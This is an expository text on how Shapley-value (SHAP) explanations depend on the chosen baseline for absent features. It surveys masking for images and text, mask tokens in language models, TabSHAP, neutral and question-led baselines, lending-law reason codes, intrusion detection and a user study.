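According to the SHAP library's documentation, the Image masker, which hides image regions, has no default fill, so the user must supply one. The options are an array of pixel values, a blur with a chosen kernel size, and two inpainting algorithms, `inpaint_telea` and `inpaint_ns`, which extend the surrounding colours into the gap. An example in the documentation uses `inpaint_telea` and estimates the attributions from 500 runs of the model. Users who copy that example also adopt its definition of absence, perhaps without noticing.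 Those who choose blur should report the kernel size, because it determines how much of the picture remains.

### Four ways to hide a word

Text seems easier because you can just remove a word. Qin and colleagues use the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Software can hide "green" in any of the following ways.

| Method | What the model receives | What remains |
|---|---|---|
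| Deletion | "He is a hand" | No trace of the word, but later words move up and the rest may form a new sentence |
| Mask token | A special token where "green" stood | The fact that a word stood there |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros in place of the word's embedding | The position, and a list that probably belongs to no word |
| Blocked attention | The whole sentence, but other words cannot draw on "green" | The length of the sentence and every position in it |

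Deleting a word can change a text's meaning instead of removing information. For example, cutting "not" from "not good" turns the phrase into praise rather than leaving the review's verdict unknown.

Ancona and colleagues used zero embeddings to explain film review classifiers. In their simplest network, each word contributed almost independently of its context, so a zero embedding only removed one term from a sum. In a network where words modify one another, no one can predict how a zero embedding will combine with the rest of the sentence.

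In a transformer's attention step, each token takes in information from other tokens. Blocking attention to a word hides it while keeping the sentence intact, but the word can still influence the output if the software blocks only some of the connections. For example, another word that has already taken in information from "green" can pass some of it on.

### What a mask token means to a model

Whether a mask token can stand for absence depends on the model's training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an attribution is valid only if training covered the altered inputs that define it. They object to the usual way of applying SHAP to text because it replaces absent tokens with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks, which most models were not trained on.

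Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, a kind of model that learns by reconstructing damaged text. In the common form of training, a mask token replaces each word with probability $t$, a noise level between 0 and 1, and the model predicts the original words. The training texts range from ones with a few gaps to ones that consist entirely of masks, so the model learns to treat the mask token as "no information at this position".

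The match with SHAP is closer than one might expect. If training draws $t$ evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that exactly $k$ of $N$ tokens are masked is

$$\int_0^1 \binom{N}{k} t^k (1-t)^{N-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{N+1},$$

the same for every $k$, as in the Shapley formula. SHAP's questions are therefore about the same mixture of gaps that the model has practised on.

This training also determines which kind of absence the mask represents. If a model has learned the task perfectly, its output for a coalition is the conditional value function, so the user doesn't need to train a separate model for every set of words. The drawbacks of that function also apply, such as credit for words that the model doesn't rely on.

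An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word of intact text, so it may have no mask token, or one that rarely appeared in its training data. If the software instead spells out the word "mask" in brackets, the model may treat the sentence as a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

Qin and colleagues nonetheless replace words with mask tokens in the inputs to 50 open-source language models. They claim that this removes a word's meaning without introducing unfamiliar input, but their discussion of masking includes no test of the claim. Madsen and colleagues argue the opposite more convincingly, although they have an interest in that view because they built a model that meets their own condition. A token gets its meaning from training, and next-word prediction doesn't teach a model that a particular token stands for a missing word.

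The disagreement affects what we can conclude from the experiments by Qin and colleagues. They split a model's output into joint terms like the one in the first worked example, with one term for each set of words. They calculated the terms from masked versions of a question, then made small changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large terms switched sign, at least doubled, or shrank by at least half.

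The proof given for the method shows that the terms add up to the model's output on every masked version. That is true for any value function, so it can't show that the mask represents absence. Part of the instability may come from the way these models react to mask tokens. Repeating the experiment with words deleted instead of masked would help to test this.

### When blocking and deleting disagree

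Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, compared two ways of hiding text on the same material. They measured information rather than SHAP values, but their quantities form a two-player game, so the comparison is easy to translate to SHAP.

They took 325 claims from student essays, each supported by exactly two premises, and used a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters to measure, in bits per token, how much the premises helped to predict the claim. They hid a premise either by leaving it out or by blocking attention to it. They define synergy as how much more both premises together help than the better one alone. The last two rows of the table, which are not in their paper, apply the Shapley formula to the averages above them.

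| Quantity (bits per token) | Premise left out | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 alone | 0.84 | 6.68 |
| Premise 2 alone | 0.82 | 6.51 |
| Both premises | 1.34 | 6.74 |
| Synergy | +0.32 | −0.09 |
| Shapley value of premise 1 | 0.68 | 3.46 |
| Shapley value of premise 2 | 0.66 | 3.28 |

With blocked attention, each premise got about five times as much credit. The sign of the synergy differed between the two methods in 59% of cases, and using the other method would have reversed the paper's finding that premises reinforce each other.

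When both premises are visible, the two methods give the model the same text, so the extra 5.4 bits in the third row must come from the starting point. The model assigns a claim a far lower probability after two blocked premises than on its own, and whichever premise appears first gets the credit for reversing that drop.

Goodall and colleagues attribute the damage to position, since a blocked premise still pushes the claim further along in the sequence. Position may not fully explain it, because LLaMA models encode position through the distance between tokens, and distances within the claim stay the same. Blocking may also have cut the claim off from the very beginning of the text, which often receives a lot of attention in such models.

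For conversations, they block attention to a speaker's messages instead of deleting them, because deletion would change how the model processes everything said afterwards. However, later replies may repeat or answer the hidden messages, so some of their content can reach the prediction indirectly. Deletion works best when the remaining text doesn't depend on what was deleted, as with two separate premises.

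### TabSHAP removes whole fields

Deletion suits tables written out as text. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) explains language models that classify table rows. Each row becomes a string such as "age:50 workclass:private", which a tokenizer may split in the middle of a field. Hiding only part of "age:50" might give the model an invalid age, which could change its prediction. TabSHAP therefore removes the field's name and value together, without a placeholder, and leaves the surrounding instructions unchanged.

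The remaining text is a well-formed list of fields, which is clearly better than broken fields. But Chaudhary and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model on complete rows, so a row with half its fields missing is readable but unlike the rows it was trained on. By Madsen and colleagues' standard, the fine-tuning should have included incomplete rows too.

The scores are also further from SHAP values than the name suggests. TabSHAP's value function measures how closely the model's class probabilities for a coalition resemble those for the full row:

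$$v(S) = 1 - \min\left\{\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}} \,\|\, P_S)}{\ln 2},\ 1\right\},$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a distance between probability distributions. A high score means that a field helps to preserve the prediction, but it doesn't say which class the field favours.

TabSHAP scores a field by taking the average value of the sampled coalitions that include it and subtracting the average of those that don't. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a tractable proxy for the Shapley formula. For the 14-field census data in their tests, TabSHAP uses 800 of the 16,384 possible coalitions, drawn almost entirely at random. About 94% of all coalitions contain between 4 and 10 fields, so the method rarely samples nearly empty rows, which carry much more weight in the Shapley formula.

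Finally, it subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to add up to one. Raw scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 become 0.78, 0.22 and 0. The lowest-ranked field always ends up with zero, whether or not the model uses it, and local accuracy no longer holds.

In tests on the census data and heart-disease records, removing fields in TabSHAP's order lowered the model's confidence faster than removing them at random or in an order derived from an XGBoost model. This is good evidence for the ranking if absence means deletion, but the test can't justify that definition because it uses the same one.

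### Comparing pictures with words

The choice is harder to avoid when one explanation covers both images and text. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) used the SHAP library to explain how six models answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame and each word as a simplified feature that could be present or absent. They set the pixels or stored features of an absent frame to zero and replaced an absent word with whitespace.

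On all four datasets, a frame typically contributed less than a word did. For every model except VideoLLaMA3, the video as a whole also contributed less than its share. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video.

They may well be right, but the comparison assumes that a blank frame removes a frame as thoroughly as whitespace removes a word. Replacing a word with whitespace is close to deleting it, but a black frame can occur in a real video, for example between two scenes. Neighbouring frames also tend to be nearly identical, so hiding one often removes little information. Repeating the analysis with hidden frames left out altogether, and with longer stretches of video treated as single features, would show how much of the difference between video and text comes from the models.

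## Whether any baseline can be justified

Black frames, average rows and mask tokens can all stand in for missing features, and earlier sections found problems with each of them. A critic could turn these problems into a general argument:

1. SHAP's attributions depend on the baseline.
2. The properties that single out the Shapley value don't single out a baseline.
3. Nothing outside SHAP singles one out either.
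4. The attributions are therefore arbitrary.

Earlier sections established the first two premises, since changing the baseline changed the attributions and SHAP's theorem holds equally well for each baseline. People who reject the third premise have looked to the decision the model supports, the model itself, and the user's question for a fact that would justify one baseline over the others.

To compare these proposals, suppose a lender's model adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income and 3 for every year of credit history, and subtracts 10 for every recently opened account. The lender approves applicants who score 100 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars, six years of history and three recent accounts scores 80 + 18 − 30 = 68, so the lender refuses the loan. Because the model is linear, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the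 applicant's value and the baseline value.

### Baselines at the decision threshold

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* chooses the baseline according to the decision the model is used to make. If a lender approves scores above 100 and refuses scores below it, a score of exactly 100 favors neither decision. The paper calls this score the neutrality value and proposes a baseline whose output equals it. The attributions then add up to the difference between the score and the threshold, here −32 points, which is clearly relevant to a refused applicant.

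The threshold fixes the total but not how to divide it among the features, because infinitely many possible applicants would score exactly 100. Three of them illustrate the problem.

| Baseline applicant | Income | Credit history | Recent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56,000, 6 years, 3 accounts | −32 | 0 | 0 |
| $40,000, 10 years, 1 account | 0 | −12 | −20 |
| $45,000, 10 years, 2 accounts | −10 | −12 | −10 |

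To narrow the choice, the paper requires a "fair" baseline, which is equally favourable on every feature. Let $C_j^{-1}(p)$ be the value of feature $j$ that a share $p$ of the data falls below. The baseline values are

$$r_j = C_j^{-1}(p) \ \text{ if a higher value raises the output}, \qquad r_j = C_j^{-1}(1-p) \ \text{ if it lowers the output}.$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, every feature improves together and the output climbs from its lowest value to its highest. If it climbs without jumps, it must pass through the threshold somewhere. Suppose that in the loan example $p = 0.6$ corresponds to the third applicant in the table, with 45,000 dollars, ten years and two accounts. That applicant is then the fair, neutral baseline. (The paper's proof assumes continuous features, so it wouldn't guarantee a solution with a count such as recent accounts, but here there is one.)

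The extra rule is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the threshold. One could just as well choose the approved applicant most similar to the refused one, or an average of everyone near 100. The rule also sets each feature separately, so it may produce a combination that no real applicant has.

Finding a neutral baseline is harder for the networks in the paper's title, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are basic neural networks with hidden layers. The method works backwards from the output and finds a neutral point for each unit. This produces many baselines, which feed different parts of a larger, equivalent network, so in effect the comparison is no longer with any one applicant. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

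The researchers compared their neutral baseline with zeros, the average, a sample of the data and the row farthest from the one being explained. They used 100 synthetic datasets and one real dataset about credit-card defaults. In one test, they removed features and tracked how confident the classifier remained in either answer. This confidence fell steadily to zero on all the data only with the neutral baseline. But if removed features take their baseline values, removing all of them leaves the neutral baseline, where the confidence is zero by design.

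In the other test, they replaced each example's most important features with averages, retrained the classifier and measured how much worse it became. The data sample did best on the synthetic data and the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data. The researchers conclude that the two baselines rank features about equally well, so the main argument for their method is the relevance of the threshold.

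### Baselines learned from the model

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the model itself to choose the baseline. As explained earlier, any value function is a sum of terms, each of which appears only when a particular set of features is present. Ren and colleagues argue that the best baseline is the one that gives this sum the fewest terms. A bad baseline removes only part of a joint effect, and the rest shows up as extra terms for smaller sets of features.

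Their example is a function like $f = (x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$ at the input (3, 4), where the output is 1. With the baseline (2, 3), switching off either feature makes the output zero. There is only one term, for the two features together, and each gets an attribution of 0.5. With the baseline (1, 1), there are four terms:

$$2 - 4z'_1 - 3z'_2 + 6z'_1 z'_2,$$

and the attributions are −1 and 0. Ren and colleagues call these attributions incorrect. They are correct for their own baseline, though, since they add up to the output of 1 minus the baseline output of 2. They are incorrect only if the simplest description of the model is also the true one.

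Counting every term is impossible with many features. Ren and colleagues instead trained the baseline values to shrink the contributions that features make when few others are present, because the leftovers appear there. They then masked parts of images and measured how many of the original terms survived and how many new ones appeared. Lower scores are better. On 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the learned baselines scored 0.12, a conditional method scored 0.40, and zero, blurred and mean values scored between 0.66 and 0.80. On 20 handwritten digits, the learned baselines had a smaller lead, scoring 0.22 against 0.30 for the mean.

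So the learned baselines do what they were trained to do. In another test, on artificial formulas, they gave correct Shapley values for every variable, while a zero baseline did so for 83% of variables and Kernel SHAP for 34%. But the researchers used the same principle of simplicity to determine the correct values, so this test can't support the principle.

Simplicity does not favor any baseline for linear terms. In the loan model, every baseline gives a constant and one term per feature. One of the test formulas contains the term $1.15(x_5 - 0.91)$, and Ren and colleagues count 0.91 as the true baseline for $x_5$. Multiplying out the bracket leaves the function unchanged but absorbs the 0.91 into a constant, so the "true" baseline here depends on how someone wrote the formula.

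The training would still produce a baseline for the loan model. If it penalises the absolute size of contributions, the baseline would be the median applicant, because medians keep those contributions smallest across the data. The baseline would then depend on the data rather than the model.

For models with strong interactions, the method does find values at which a joint effect disappears. This is useful to a researcher who wants a compact description of a network, but it is less obvious why a refused applicant should care about a comparison with those values.

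### Compared with whom?

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, leave the choice of baseline to the person who wants the explanation. They draw on psychological research holding that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives a student a B+, a useful explanation compares the work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every submission. They therefore want users to state a question first and use it to choose the baseline inputs.

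The refused applicant could ask why they scored below the typical applicant, or how they differed from people who only just got a loan. Suppose the two groups have the following averages.

| Compared with | Average applicant | Average score | Income | Credit history | Recent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $40,000, 8 years, 2 accounts | 84 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Those just approved | $50,000, 8 years, 2 accounts | 104 | −20 | −6 | −10 |

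Income gets an attribution of zero in the first comparison and is the main reason in the second. Neither answer is wrong, because the applicant earns as much as applicants usually do but 10,000 dollars less than those who narrowly succeeded.

Merrick and Taly found a milder version of this in real data. They trained a model with five features to predict defaults on Lending Club loans, and explained why it gave a high-income borrower a risk score of 0.28, too high for approval. Compared with all applications, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, these rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The main reason for the score was the number of recently opened accounts in both comparisons, with attributions of 0.10 and 0.11. The margins of error were below 0.001, so sampling doesn't explain the differences.

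A chosen group of references can still be too mixed for one average to summarize the attributions. In another of their models, which predicted hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative values cancelled. It had the largest attribution of any feature against more than 60% of the individual references.

Merrick and Taly suggest clustering the references by the attributions they produce. For a well-educated person with a low predicted chance of a high income, 55% of the references formed a cluster that resembled this person, so there was almost no difference in prediction to explain. The attributions highlighted capital gains for a cluster of 4% of the references and education for a cluster of 2%.

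Another natural comparison group is people similar to the person whose prediction is being explained. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues give more weight to references near the explained input. In one of their examples, the model's output jumps when a feature passes zero. Ordinary SHAP gives that feature the same attribution however far above zero it is. Their version gives it less as the input moves away from the jump, because its neighbours are then all on the same side of zero. The user has to decide what counts as near, and very narrow settings made some attributions noisy.

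One worry about this approach is that people can choose a comparison group that gives the explanation they want. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing income could compare each refused applicant with approved applicants who earn the same, and income's attribution would always be zero. Even a question asked in good faith is rarely precise. "Just approved" could mean within 5 points of the threshold or within 20, and this year or over the past decade. The question also doesn't settle whether to fill in absent features with the marginal or the conditional form.

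US credit law has had to deal with the same choice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The official commentary on section 1002.9(b)(2) has long declined to prescribe one method for lenders that use credit scores. It describes two acceptable ones: list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or below the average of all applicants. It also accepts methods with substantially similar results. (The regulator can revise the commentary, so lenders need to check the current wording.)

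In a points system like the one above, those shortfalls equal the attributions in the table. One accepted method would therefore put recent accounts first, and the other income. The commentary narrows the options to a few sensible comparisons and lets the lender choose among them.

The third premise of the critic's argument is therefore too strong. The question a person wants answered is a fact outside SHAP, and it rules out most baselines. Someone who asks why they were denied a loan doesn't want to be compared with a person who has no income and no credit history. SHAP values depend on the baseline in the way the distance to Paris depends on where you start, and neither is arbitrary once you have named the starting point.

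The argument still holds where the question being asked doesn't favour one baseline over another. For example, someone who asks why a classifier labelled an image as a dog has no reason to prefer grey patches to blurred ones. If the two give different attributions, the difference is arbitrary, and an analyst can only try both.

### Normal traffic as the reference

In network security, the comparison group seems easy to name, because an analyst who receives an alert wants to know how the flagged connection differs from harmless ones. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, use benign training records as SHAP's background dataset. With Kernel SHAP, they also repair the mixed records to obey the rules of network traffic. For example, they set TCP-only flags to zero in any record that uses another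 protocol.

For two other attribution methods, the same researchers use a training record close to the classifier's decision threshold as the baseline, which is neutral in the sense described earlier. These methods therefore explain what moved the record being explained away from the threshold, whereas SHAP explains what distinguishes it from normal traffic.

The results don't show whether benign records are a better reference. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well attributions matched the change in a neural network's output when they replaced top-ranked features with averages. Across four datasets, SHAP's mean correlation was 0.63 in its standard configuration and 0.62 in the new one. They list separating the effects of references and repairs as future work. Because the test replaces features with averages, it also doesn't measure how an alert differs from benign traffic.

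The researchers' two methods that use the same threshold reference agreed closely, with rank correlations above 0.91 on three of the four datasets. The shared reference probably explains part of this agreement, as the researchers note, but two methods can agree even when the reference they share is not useful.

Someone who chooses a benign background must still decide which benign traffic to include. The background here covers all the protocols in the training data, so SHAP compares a suspicious web request partly with harmless traffic of other kinds. An analyst might prefer to compare it only with benign web requests.

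### Whether people do better with one choice

If no argument can establish which baseline is right, an experiment might still show which one helps people most. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using data on maternal health, credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud. For each case they saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

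The attributions used one of eight definitions of absence, which the study assigned at random without telling participants which one. The table gives odds ratios for six of the definitions. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each definition with no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation. A ratio above 1 means better odds.

| What replaces absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
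|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean values | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Data rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values that fit the present ones (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Data rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the eight reliably made decisions more accurate, though with standard errors of around 0.2, a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Confidence rose, most clearly with the conditional form, mean values and a counterfactual form that compares each case with altered versions that would get a different decision. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may lead people to trust a model more without judging its cases any better.

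A baseline of zeros did best on a standard faithfulness test, which removes features in order of importance, but participants found it the most confusing. Their confusion is plausible, because in the health data a zero baseline compares a pregnant woman with somebody whose clinical measurements are all zero. More generally, the usual automatic measures of explanation quality did not predict higher clarity or confidence.

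The baseline in the last row of the table is the closest to what Merrick and Taly recommend, since it compares a case only with cases that received a certain kind of score. Participants found it confusing, but the problem may not lie with question-led baselines themselves. The interface was identical in all conditions, so it presumably didn't name the comparison group. "Your income counted against you, compared with people who were just approved" is clear, but it loses most of its meaning without the second half. A fairer test would also show participants the question that the explanation answers.

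The study's attributions were also sometimes inaccurate. To produce them fast enough, the researchers trained neural networks to predict them, and they describe the predictions as accurate. For most definitions, the top-ranked feature matched that of a careful Kernel SHAP calculation in 80% to 90% of cases, but for the conditional and counterfactual forms it matched in only 63% and 53%. Those two forms raised participants' confidence the most, so participants were often reassured by an explanation that ranked the wrong feature first under its own definition.

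The clearest explanations came from drawing the value of each absent feature separately. This ignores all connections between features, so it tends to create more unrealistic inputs than the marginal form does. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend the three forms based on real data for their clarity, but only this one was reliably clearer than average. Clarity can be a reason for a designer to prefer a style of explanation, but it isn't evidence that the attributions answer the user's question.

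### Stating the comparison

Sarpong and Commey respond to the lack of a universal choice with a ten-item reporting checklist. It asks studies to state the mathematical choices behind their attributions, and two of these matter most for SHAP:

- *The value function*, or what it means for a feature to be absent. The main options are a single reference input, the marginal form and the conditional form.
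- *The reference*, or what the explained input is compared with. This could be a fixed point such as all zeros, the average input, a sample of the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence.

They also argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That preference doesn't help in choosing between two background datasets, because the attributions from both satisfy the same axioms. The two sets of attributions answer different questions, so the question belongs in the report too, alongside the reference meant to answer it.

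For the refused loan, the lender would say that it used the marginal form and that the background consisted of approved applicants with scores between, for example, 100 and 108. It would also report how many there were, when they applied, and their average score of 104. The applicant could then read the −20 for income as a comparison with those people, and could ask for the same calculation with all applicants as the background.
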